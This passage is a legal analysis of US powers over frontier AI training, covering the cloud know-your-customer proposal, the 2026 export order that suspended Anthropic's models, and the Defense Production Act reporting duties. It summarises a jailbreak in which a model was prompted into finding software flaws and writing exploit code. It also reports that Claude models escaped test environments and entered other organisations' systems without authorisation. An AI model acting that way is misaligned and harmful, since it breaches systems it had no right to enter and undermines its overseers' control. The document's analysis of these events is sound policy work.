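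Commerce asked for comments in September 2021 and received 21, but it had not proposed a rule when President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, on AI, in October 2023. In section 4.2(c), Biden told Commerce to require a report whenever a foreign person deals with a US cloud company to train a large model that might be useful for "malicious cyber-enabled activity". The reference to cyber activity connects AI training to the emergency Obama declared in 2015. Biden did not declare a new emergency, and in the White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023) he described his order as a further step to deal with Obama's. The Institute for Law & AI found this part of the order much less controversial than the reporting duty it placed on developers, which relied on the Defense Production Act.

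### What cloud companies would have had to do

Commerce combined the two orders in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The proposed rule covers any US person who offers processing, storage or similar resources on which customers can run software of their choice. It excludes foreign subsidiaries of US cloud companies unless they resell the parent's services.

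A cloud company would first have to find out which of its customers were foreign, which means collecting some information from everyone who applies for an account. From foreign customers it must obtain:

- name and address, and the places from which they will use the service
- means and source of payment
- email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses from which they use the account, with dates and times

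A cloud provider must verify a foreign customer's identity, through documents or other means, before opening the account, and keep the records for two years after the account closes or was last used. Commerce left out national identity numbers because commenters considered them too burdensome to check.

The checks extend to a customer's beneficial owners, meaning individuals who own at least 25% of it or exercise substantial control over it. An American start-up could therefore fall under the rule because of one large shareholder in Berlin. Anyone located in the United States counts as a US person, so the start-up would not be covered if that shareholder lived in Boston. Once a cloud company has established that a customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons, it has no further duties for that account.

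Foreign resellers of US cloud services would have to run the same checks. If a reseller failed to do so and did not fix the problem, the US company would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

The training reports are a separate duty. Suppose a French developer rents 32,500 H100s in Virginia for the 90-day run calculated earlier. The cloud company would have 15 days from the transaction to report the developer's identity and payment details, the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, and the type of chip. It would also have to describe how the model's weights are protected and list any security incidents from the previous four years that exposed them. The company can estimate the operations from its billing records, but it would probably have to ask the developer about the security of the weights.

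An American company must also report if it invests in a foreign start-up partly with cloud credits and has reason to believe that the start-up will use them to train a covered model. The duty can begin partway through a training run if a change of plan turns a small model into a large one. The developer never has to wait for government approval before it starts training.

The proposal contains no compute threshold. Commerce would define a covered model later, in interpretive rules that might include an amount of compute, and until then the order supplied an interim figure of 10^26 operations. Leaving the definition to interpretive rules looks like a legal weakness. Agencies can issue such rules without public comment because they only explain existing duties, but Commerce described its definitions as binding. A cloud company could argue that a threshold that determines who must report creates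 a new duty and needs the full rulemaking procedure.

A company that broke the rule would face IEEPA's penalties. The civil maximum is $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the French developer's run costs:

32,500 chips × 2,160 hours × $2 ≈ $140 million

The cloud company could thus owe up to $280 million for failing to report it. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison.

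The Commerce Department could also prohibit or restrict accounts for foreign persons who use American servers for cyberattacks, or for everyone in a country where many such attacks originate. A cloud provider could avoid the identity checks by adopting an approved programme against abuse of its services, but it would still have to file the training reports.

### What became of the proposal

Even sympathetic commenters wanted to separate the identity checks from the training reports. Feldgoise and Dohmen, in *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, called the identity checks an important step but advised delaying the AI provisions until allies adopted matching ones. Otherwise, a foreign developer could presumably avoid the reports by renting from a cloud company in an allied country. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for two separate rules and thought good security practices would do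 more against hackers than identity checks would.

The comment period closed in April 2024, and Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, whose summary was based on a copy from March 2025. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which ended the instruction to require training reports and checks by foreign resellers. His own 2021 order remained in force, so Commerce could still finish the rule requiring identity checks for direct customers. The emergency was also still in use, as Biden had relied on it for another cybersecurity order days before he left office, according to the White House's *Message to the Congress on Strengthening and Promoting Innovation* (2025).

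In May 2026 it was still legal to rent advanced chips to Chinese companies, even in data centres on US soil, as Tan (2026) reported in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*. The export rule of November 2026 covers data centres abroad but not those rentals in the United States. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably rent in the United States but prefer other countries, because the US government has more power to collect intelligence at home. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, American intelligence agencies can already demand information from US cloud companies about foreigners abroad. That is one argument for letting Chinese developers stay on American servers, though the intelligence only helps a regulator who is allowed to see it.

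### The limits of IEEPA

The President may use IEEPA's powers only after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad, and only to deal with that threat. Presidents have not found these conditions hard to meet. The Institute for Law & AI counted 71 emergencies under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, 65 of which relied solely or mainly on IEEPA. The first, over the Iranian hostage crisis, is still in force after more than four decades.

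The requirement still limits which dangers a rule on AI training can address. The emergency Obama declared concerns cyberattacks, so it gives weak support for requiring a report on a foreign model that is good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking. A President could fix that by declaring another emergency. These powers would be harder to use if an American lab lost control of its own model, because that danger does not come from abroad.

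IEEPA also requires a foreign interest in the regulated property or transaction. The French developer in Virginia clearly has one because it holds a contract to use the chips, but an American developer renting the same chips does not. A government lawyer might argue that the American developer's foreign shareholders are enough, because the statute covers property in which a foreign national has "any interest". But IEEPA would then cover almost every large American company, and I doubt a court would accept that Congress intended this in 1977.

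Finally, IEEPA exempts personal communications and "information or informational materials". Congress wanted to keep sanctions from restricting books, films and news, but it is unsettled whether model weights count as information under this exemption. The 2024 proposal mostly avoids the question because it regulates the rental of machines, but a rule that stopped the French developer from downloading its finished model would raise it directly.

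### What the tariff ruling means for cloud companies

*Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) is the main authority on how far these emergency powers go. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs in response. The Supreme Court held that a power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to impose tariffs.

The majority gave "regulate" its ordinary meaning, to control something or subject it to rules. It acknowledged that this covers much of what a government does, but said it does not normally include taxation. The government could not name any statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax, and IEEPA also lets the President regulate exports, which the Constitution forbids taxing. The majority added that the other verbs in the list, such as "investigate", "compel" and "prohibit", each describe something a President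 might do in "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". The justices declined to define the outer limits of the power over imports.

A cloud company that rents chips to a French developer is a domestic actor engaged in foreign commerce, so requiring it to identify that customer and report the customer's training run fits the majority's description well. These duties also have a firmer basis in the text than the tariffs had, because a separate paragraph of IEEPA lets the President require anyone to keep records of covered transactions and provide information about them. The Commerce Department would therefore not have to rely on the word "regulate" alone. It probably could not charge foreign customers a levy on each chip-hour, even to pay for the scheme, because the levy would raise revenue.

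The three justices who applied the major questions doctrine gave weight to the tariffs' novelty and size. No President had used IEEPA to impose tariffs in its half-century, and the government had estimated their effect on the federal deficit at $4 trillion. Identity checks and reports look modest by comparison. Even a requirement that foreign customers get a licence before a large training run might survive, since IEEPA expressly allows the President to act through licences. The doctrine would become a serious obstacle if the government used foreign shareholders, or a few foreign customers, to justify supervising American developers in general.

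### Proposals to cover every large customer

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes a scheme that would go further than the Commerce rule. Cloud companies would check any customer whose computing use exceeds a threshold. The threshold would be a total number of operations, which a cloud company can work out from the chip-hours it bills. The French developer's run, for example, would be billed as 70.2 million H100-hours.

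Cloud companies would keep records, look for fraud, and report customers who match a profile the government considers high-risk. The government would adjust the compute threshold as training becomes more efficient. Cloud companies would also need to cooperate with one another, because a developer might otherwise split its work among several companies to stay below the threshold.

Egan and Heim prefer identity checks on cloud customers to relying on chip export controls alone, because a cloud company can stop providing computing power at any time, while nobody can recall a chip after it is sold. They oppose a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers, which they think would take business from American companies and encourage China to build its own capacity.

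Heim and colleagues propose that cloud companies protect models from theft, record how much compute customers use, verify what customers have told the government, and in some cases enforce the rules by cutting off access. For example, if a developer reported a training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP but its cloud company had billed for twice that, verification would expose the discrepancy. A cloud company could also refuse to run a model for a developer that lacked a required licence. Heim and colleagues recommend extending record-keeping and verification to domestic customers at the frontier, since dangerous models may well come from American developers.

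Extending identity checks to domestic customers would need a new statute. IEEPA does not cover transactions with no foreign interest, and export law does not cover a rental between two American companies in the United States. The Commerce Department could ask cloud companies to check domestic customers voluntarily, but it could not punish a company that refused. Congress would have little difficulty establishing its authority to pass such a statute, because a California developer that pays for computing power in Virginia is taking part in interstate commerce.

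### The search objection

A duty to hand over customer records also has to satisfy the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and protects businesses as well as homes. The closest precedent concerns hotels. Los Angeles required hotel owners to record guest details, including name, address, vehicle and payment method, and to show the register to any police officer who asked. An owner who refused could be jailed for up to six months. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the inspection requirement 5–4 because owners could not get a neutral decision-maker to review a demand before they faced a penalty.

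The hotel owners had not challenged the duty to keep a register, and the procedure the majority described is easy for police to follow. Police can issue an administrative subpoena without evidence of a crime, and an owner who objects can ask a neutral official to cancel it before complying. Most owners will hand over the register without objecting. The government can inspect a few closely regulated industries, such as firearms dealing and mining, without giving owners this chance to object, but the majority refused to add hotels to them. Cloud computing has a much shorter history of regulation than hotels do, so it would be a poor candidate for this exception.

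The training reports in the 2024 proposal are easier to defend than the hotel inspections, because a cloud company would know in advance what it had to report and when. In 1974 the Supreme Court upheld a similar duty on banks to report large cash transactions. Commerce's power to ask follow-up questions is harder to defend. After receiving a report, Commerce could request more information about anything that presents a national security concern, and the company would have 15 days to answer. The proposal lets a company contest a penalty by petitioning the Secretary of Commerce, who is not a neutral party. Letting companies challenge a request before complying would probably fix the constitutional problem with little burden on the government.

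The digital-rights group CDT (2024) argued that the proposed reports would bypass the Stored Communications Act, which requires the government to obtain a subpoena, court order or warrant before it gets certain customer records from providers of online services. Commerce cannot use a rule issued under one act of Congress to override another, unless the act authorizing the rule allows it. Congress could settle the conflict between the statutes by passing a law to cover domestic customers. CDT also warned that the identity files would attract thieves.

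### Labs that rent and labs that own

The Commerce proposal covers a lab only if it or one of its beneficial owners is foreign. Egan and Heim would also cover American labs above the threshold. Under both proposals, the government gets its information from the cloud provider, which has the billing records and can close the account if the lab refuses to identify itself.

The proposed rule applies to a product "offered to a consumer", so it does not cover a lab that trains on its own chips in its own data centre, even if the lab has foreign owners. Tan notes that a sale of chips to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if the buyer has a foreign parent. Such a company could buy 32,500 chips in Texas and train on them with no cloud company to file a report. IEEPA might support a separate duty on that company, because its foreign owner has an interest in the chips, but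 the 2024 proposal does not contain one. IEEPA provides no basis for such a duty on an American lab with American owners.

Egan and Heim recognized the problem and suggested that large technology companies might have to monitor and record their own internal use of compute. The law would then regulate conduct rather than a rental, and a company has less reason to be candid in records about itself than a supplier has in records about its customers.

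Rules that apply only to rented chips also give developers a reason to buy their own. A reporting duty alone would have little effect, since reporting a $140 million training run is much less trouble than building a data centre. The effect would be larger if cloud companies could interrupt a run because the customer lacked a licence, or if developers feared that reports to the government would leak. Leading developers already have commercial reasons to own more of their chips, and smaller ones mostly can't afford to. The higher the government sets the threshold, the more the scheme depends on customers who could avoid it by building their own data centres.

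## The June 2026 export order against Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could receive its two newest Claude models. No chip had crossed a border, and the models' weights had stayed on their servers. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the US government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The order lasted 18 days. It matters for a company's internal use of its own models because export law covers some of the company's dealings with its staff.

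### The letter and the shutdown

Anthropic had released the two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. They share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on software security. The safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that block a request or answer that appears to aid a cyberattack. A jailbreak is a technique for getting around these safeguards.

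Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required an individual licence for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide", according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The letter also covered foreign persons inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

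On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 was back online the next day.

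Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks in the models, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work with it on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models (letter quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Anthropic's own list of commitments was more specific: expanded early access for government testers to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a voluntary industry-wide standard. It had also trained a new classifier that blocked the reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

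The dispute over two models ended with promises about later ones. Anthropic also kept coordinating with the government on which other partners could have Mythos 5, although it no longer needed a licence to supply them.

### What the government and Anthropic said about the danger

An administration official said that another company had reported a jailbreak, and that Commerce acted after failing to persuade Anthropic to pause the release (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). The other company was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computing power. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Another official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" (Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026)).

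Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 into identifying a number of software flaws and writing code that showed how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic warned in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all frontier model releases.

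These tests are good evidence that Amazon's technique gave a foreign hacker nothing new. They don't rule out that someone had a better technique, and Anthropic expects someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually. The government has not published its evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter was based on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon, according to S&P Global (2026). He said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within Commerce. By Anthropic's account, that centre's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had also tested Fable 5 with the government before release and received its approval to deploy (The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models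 being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)).

### "Is informed" letters and the powers behind this one

BIS usually changes licence requirements by publishing a rule, but it can act faster by sending an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. In August 2022, BIS used such a letter to require Nvidia to get a licence before selling its most advanced data-centre chips to China. General chip controls followed in October. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that letters often come before wider public restrictions. It finds nothing new in the use of a letter but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The letters on chips concerned specific counterparties, whereas the letter to Anthropic covered every foreigner in the world.

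The procedure has few checks. Kessler testified that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications, do not have to approve a letter. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* observed that nothing about the June order had appeared in the Federal Register.

One of the two sources of authority Lutnick cited was section 744.22 of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be diverted to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. The provision is a poor fit for a worldwide ban, since most foreigners have no connection with those countries' military intelligence services. The government could answer that a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account from anywhere, so a ban limited to a few countries would fail. But that argument would justify a worldwide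 licence requirement for almost any online service that a hostile government might want to use.

The other legal basis was a clause of the Export Control Reform Act, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), which authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Commerce had apparently never used it before. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that they said the section requires. In their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether Commerce had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

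To cover foreigners inside the United States, Lutnick relied on the deemed export rule. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, if an engineer in San Francisco shows controlled chip designs to a French colleague on a work visa, that counts as exporting them to France. The rule would not apply if the colleague had a green card, because US citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons.

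### Whether answering a prompt releases technology

Whether Commerce had authority over Anthropic's users depends on what, if anything, they receive. Rozenshtein distinguishes the model's weights, its outputs and access to the running model.

Weights are the easiest to treat as technology, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would have applied mainly to Anthropic's foreign employees and would not have affected the public's access.

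Rozenshtein argues that an answer from a model could be an export if it explained how to build a controlled item for carrying out cyberattacks. The EAR control some of these items, and define technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* accepts that this argument would avoid the problem of release, since Anthropic plainly releases each answer to the user. But it objects that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help to build. He also restricted answers that the models had not yet given, most of which would have been unrelated to such items.

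The remaining question is access. Harvard Law Review relies on a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that a release has to reveal the technology and that "theoretical or potential access" is not enough. A Fable user sends a prompt and gets a reply, but never sees the weights, architecture or source code. BIS's old opinions that cloud computing is not an export also weigh against treating this access as an export, and the law firm Mayer Brown noted on Mondaq that they were still on BIS's website in 2026. The opinions are less of a problem for the rule on rented chips, where BIS can at least point to a chip that somebody shipped.

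The government's best reply relies on distillation, in which a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese labs such as DeepSeek copy its models' abilities this way. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model, giving access to it starts to look like slowly releasing it. Harvard Law Review counters by comparing distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer converts into object code that it can run. A skilled engineer can work backwards from object code to source code, but the deemed export rule still expressly excludes object code.

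This comparison is strong for foreign users inside the United States, where the deemed export rule applies. It is weaker for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an export. But the government still has to show that Anthropic sent the model itself abroad, and Anthropic sent only the model's answers.

Anthropic could also plausibly have used the EAR's exemption for software that is already widely disseminated, according to Harvard Law Review. If answering prompts releases a model, Anthropic had already released Fable 5 to a very large public. Otherwise the exemption looks doubtful, because Anthropic kept the weights secret.

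Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, makes the government's case from the law's purpose. Export controls have always covered intangible technology, and a model that can help with cyberattacks is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to control. That may be a good reason for Congress to extend the statute, but a court looking for the statute's best reading would probably want more than an argument from purpose, particularly since the House voted in January for a bill that would add remote access to the statute.

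Commerce could have taken the tidier step of adding certain models to its published control list. The AI Diffusion Rule had created an entry for model weights, but the administration had stopped enforcing it. Mayer Brown suggests using a temporary category of the list for AI models once Commerce has settled on technical criteria. Other developers could then see what would make their own models subject to export controls.

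### Why no court ruled on the order

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, but a customer challenged it in court. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to vacate the order (The Next Web (2026)). The company argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the export statute, and also cited the emergency powers act's exemption for informational materials.

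Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the firm of Legion's lawyers. The court therefore decided no legal question in *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, and Commerce could send a similar letter at any time. A control that lasts 18 days is hard to test in court because the government can withdraw it before a judge reaches the merits. A company that depends on BIS for other licences, or hopes for a quick settlement, also has good reason not to sue. HSF Kramer advised its clients that cooperation may bring faster and better results than litigation.

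### Foreign employees and models kept in-house

The doubts about prompts do not apply to a company whose foreign employees work directly with weights. Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review agree that access to weights is probably a release of technology. The deemed export rule does not require a sale, a customer or a fee, so it can apply to a lab that uses its model only internally.

Suppose a lab with 200 researchers in Texas, 50 of them on work visas, is training a model of its own that it will never sell. If BIS sent it a letter about that model, the lab would need a licence before any of the 50 could handle the weights. The requirement could start during training, because researchers work with the weights long before the model is finished. BIS might in principle ask for security measures or test results in return for granting the licence.

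Mayer Brown warned that, on a broad reading of the order, companies could need licences for foreign employees who only develop or maintain AI systems. Anthropic's foreign staff were in roughly this position for two weeks, until Lutnick's second letter exempted them. Rozenshtein pointed out that restricting foreign employees in this way might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. He thought American labs would struggle to recruit abroad if the restriction lasted.

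This power leaves large gaps in the oversight of training. The lab in Texas could take the 50 researchers off the project and continue with the other 150, and BIS would have no further authority over it. A lab that employs only citizens and permanent residents would have nothing to license, and the same is true of a self-supplying lab. BIS also has to know that the model exists. It learned about the Fable jailbreak because Amazon, which had access to the model, reported it, but outsiders can't test a model that a lab keeps to itself. Because the government has repealed its general control on weights, a lab doesn't need a license until BIS writes to it or issues a new rule.

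### The voluntary testing framework

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models", so the category depends on a model's capabilities, not its training compute. Developers could voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with the government to select those partners.

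Section 3(c) of the executive order provides that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. But section 5 preserves every power agencies already have by law, and Commerce used one of those powers. The June letter was therefore consistent with the order's wording, even if it was hard to reconcile with its spirit.

On 26 June, two weeks after the letter, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this bad news. He wrote separately that he had no objection to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Officials reportedly finished the general framework in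 early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. It concedes that no single step created a licensing system, but says the steps together amount to one because the government now decides which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. It worries that an administration could use this control to favour friendly companies or to demand changes to models' outputs. The free-market R Street Institute similarly called the June letter the mandatory preclearance that the executive order had disclaimed.

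The administration maintains that the scheme is voluntary. On the day Trump signed the order, the White House science office wrote that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models", which it said would chill free speech and innovation (quoted in Haug Partners' *AI Regulation in Development?*). Officials describe the letter to Anthropic as a response to one specific danger, sent after a request had failed. The administration has a point legally, because OpenAI could have launched GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June without breaking any law, whereas a licensing system would have required it to get permission first.

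But Kessler himself linked the two. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next lab come forward, he replied that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's distribution, and that companies now know this. His statement makes it hard to regard the framework as purely voluntary for a company with a large public product. The framework is also hard to challenge in court, because a company that agrees to a request has no order to contest.

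### What a company risks by declining

A developer that declines early testing risks a letter like the one Anthropic received, possibly within days of a launch. The letter did so much damage because Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say it may collect citizenship data. A company that could reliably check nationality would lose only its foreign customers, so the threat of a letter would weaken as these checks improve.

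Cooperating with the government gives a developer limited protection. Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before the launch and still received the letter. Its relations with the administration were already bad because it had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had threatened to use the Defense Production Act against it and labelled it a supply chain risk, measures that a judge found "illegal and baseless" (WNYC's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). Outsiders can't tell how much this history contributed to the June letter, but a developer deciding whether to refuse a government request will probably take it into account.

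A lab that keeps its model in-house has much less to lose, because it has no launch to delay and no customers to cut off. BIS could threaten only its foreign researchers' access. The executive order barely affects such a lab, because the review period is counted back from a planned release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also warned of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part.

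### The White House accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, does cover training. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, committed to monitoring their models' capabilities and alignment during both training and deployment, and to preventing models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team is to check these controls, an outside auditor is to assess them, and an independent board committee is to oversee the arrangement.

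Monitoring during training addresses a danger that export law mostly misses, which is that a model can enter outside systems without authorisation before anyone has bought access to it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation.

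The signatories met administration officials on 3 December and set dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
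| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have the independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. It names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose its own. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the White House meeting but did not sign (Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*). A company that missed the December deadline would break a public promise to the President, and the Commerce Department could send it a letter, but only to restrict exports of its models. The letter could not order the company to hire an auditor, though Commerce might agree to lift the restriction if the company hired one.

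The signatories accepted that the accord's measures might eventually become law. A statute could apply to training directly, but its reach would depend heavily on how Congress defines who is covered. The draft Great American AI Act, which two House members published in June, would require large developers to adopt plans against catastrophic risks before they deploy new models. It defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in revenue, so it might never cover a lab that sells nothing.

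## Reporting on training runs under the Defense Production Act

Besides placing duties on cloud companies, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and owners of the largest computing clusters to report their machines. Neither reporting duty depended on a sale, an export or a foreign customer. Biden imposed both under the Defense Production Act (DPA), a Korean War statute that lets the President collect information from industry and direct production for national defence. No other federal duty in the United States has applied to training itself.

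### What developers and cluster owners had to report

Section 4.2(a) of the order told the Commerce Department to require reports "on an ongoing basis" from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of weights that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. A company had to report:

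- its current and planned training, and how it protected the training process from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers probe a model for dangerous abilities and flaws, and what the company had done in response

Until the government had written guidance on red-teaming, companies had to include in their reports any test results on a few listed dangers, such as whether the model made biological weapons easier to develop or could copy itself. The order did not clearly require anyone to run such tests.

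Any company, individual or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster had to report the cluster's location and computing power, even if nobody had trained a model on it.

Commerce had begun requiring reports by 29 January 2024, according to its social media accounts, but the Institute for Law & AI found no public details of what it asked. In September 2024 BIS proposed a regulation that would require companies to notify it each quarter of any training run or cluster above the thresholds that they had under way or planned within six months. BIS would then send each company questions on the same subjects as in the order, and the company would have 30 days to answer. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds.

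Section 4.2(b) of the order had set interim thresholds until Commerce wrote its own, and BIS kept most of them:

| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | BIS proposal (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | No separate threshold |
| Cluster: theoretical speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second |
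| Cluster: network between machines | Over 100 gigabits per second, in one data centre | Over 300 gigabits per second |

The cluster threshold equals the theoretical maximum of about 100,000 H100s, if an owner counts 16-bit operations:

10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 100,000

The order did not specify a bit length, and an H100 can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so someone with 60,000 chips could not be sure whether to report them. A lab that owned 32,500 H100s, the number in the earlier calculation, would have had to report its 90-day training run but not its cluster. The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one, and about 100 H100s could reach it in a month.

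BIS had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The power to collect reports survived because it comes from section 705 of the DPA. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the older Executive Order 13603 delegates that power to Commerce, so Commerce could survey AI developers again without a new statute. The obstacle is mostly political, since the Trump administration has disclaimed any general oversight of new models.

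### Who has to answer under section 705

Section 705 lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Its main condition, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), is that the President may seek information from "any person" as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforce or administer the Act. The President may also make people keep records, inspect their premises and take sworn testimony. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The government must keep most of what it collects confidential.

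BIS has mainly used this power for industrial base assessments, which are surveys of industries that matter to defence. It completed one on information and communications technology supply chains in February 2022, and it last assessed the American AI sector in 1994, according to the Institute for Law & AI. These surveys are still common. In November 2026 the Pentagon and BIS announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities to find out what is limiting additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing (Newsroom America).

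Section 705 applies to "any person", which includes a lab that owns its chips, exports nothing and has no foreign owner or customer. Export law and emergency powers do not reach such a lab, but section 705 does, because the lab has information about an industry that matters to national defence. The government can ask it about a training run that is in progress or only planned, without needing a licence application or a cloud company's billing records.

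A self-supplying lab is also a person under section 705, and the order's duty to report clusters covered those who develop a cluster as well as those who acquire one. Under the statute's wording, a lab that made its own chips would therefore have had to report them. But section 705 covers such a lab only if the Constitution allows Congress to give the President power over someone who trades with nobody.

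The 2024 proposal applied to US citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under US law, and anyone located in the United States, so a French company training in France would have had no duty to report. If it rented a very large cluster in Virginia, the American owner would have had to report the cluster, and the separate duty on cloud companies would have covered the training run.

A lab that owns its hardware would also be reporting on itself, with no cloud company to contradict it. A $10,000 fine is trivial next to a run that costs $140 million, so deterrence would have to come mostly from the possibility of prison.

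Section 705 only authorizes the government to collect information. If a developer had reported that its model was good at designing pathogens, Commerce could not have used section 705 to stop the training run or order better security for the weights. It would have needed another legal power or the developer's cooperation.

### The objections to the reporting duty

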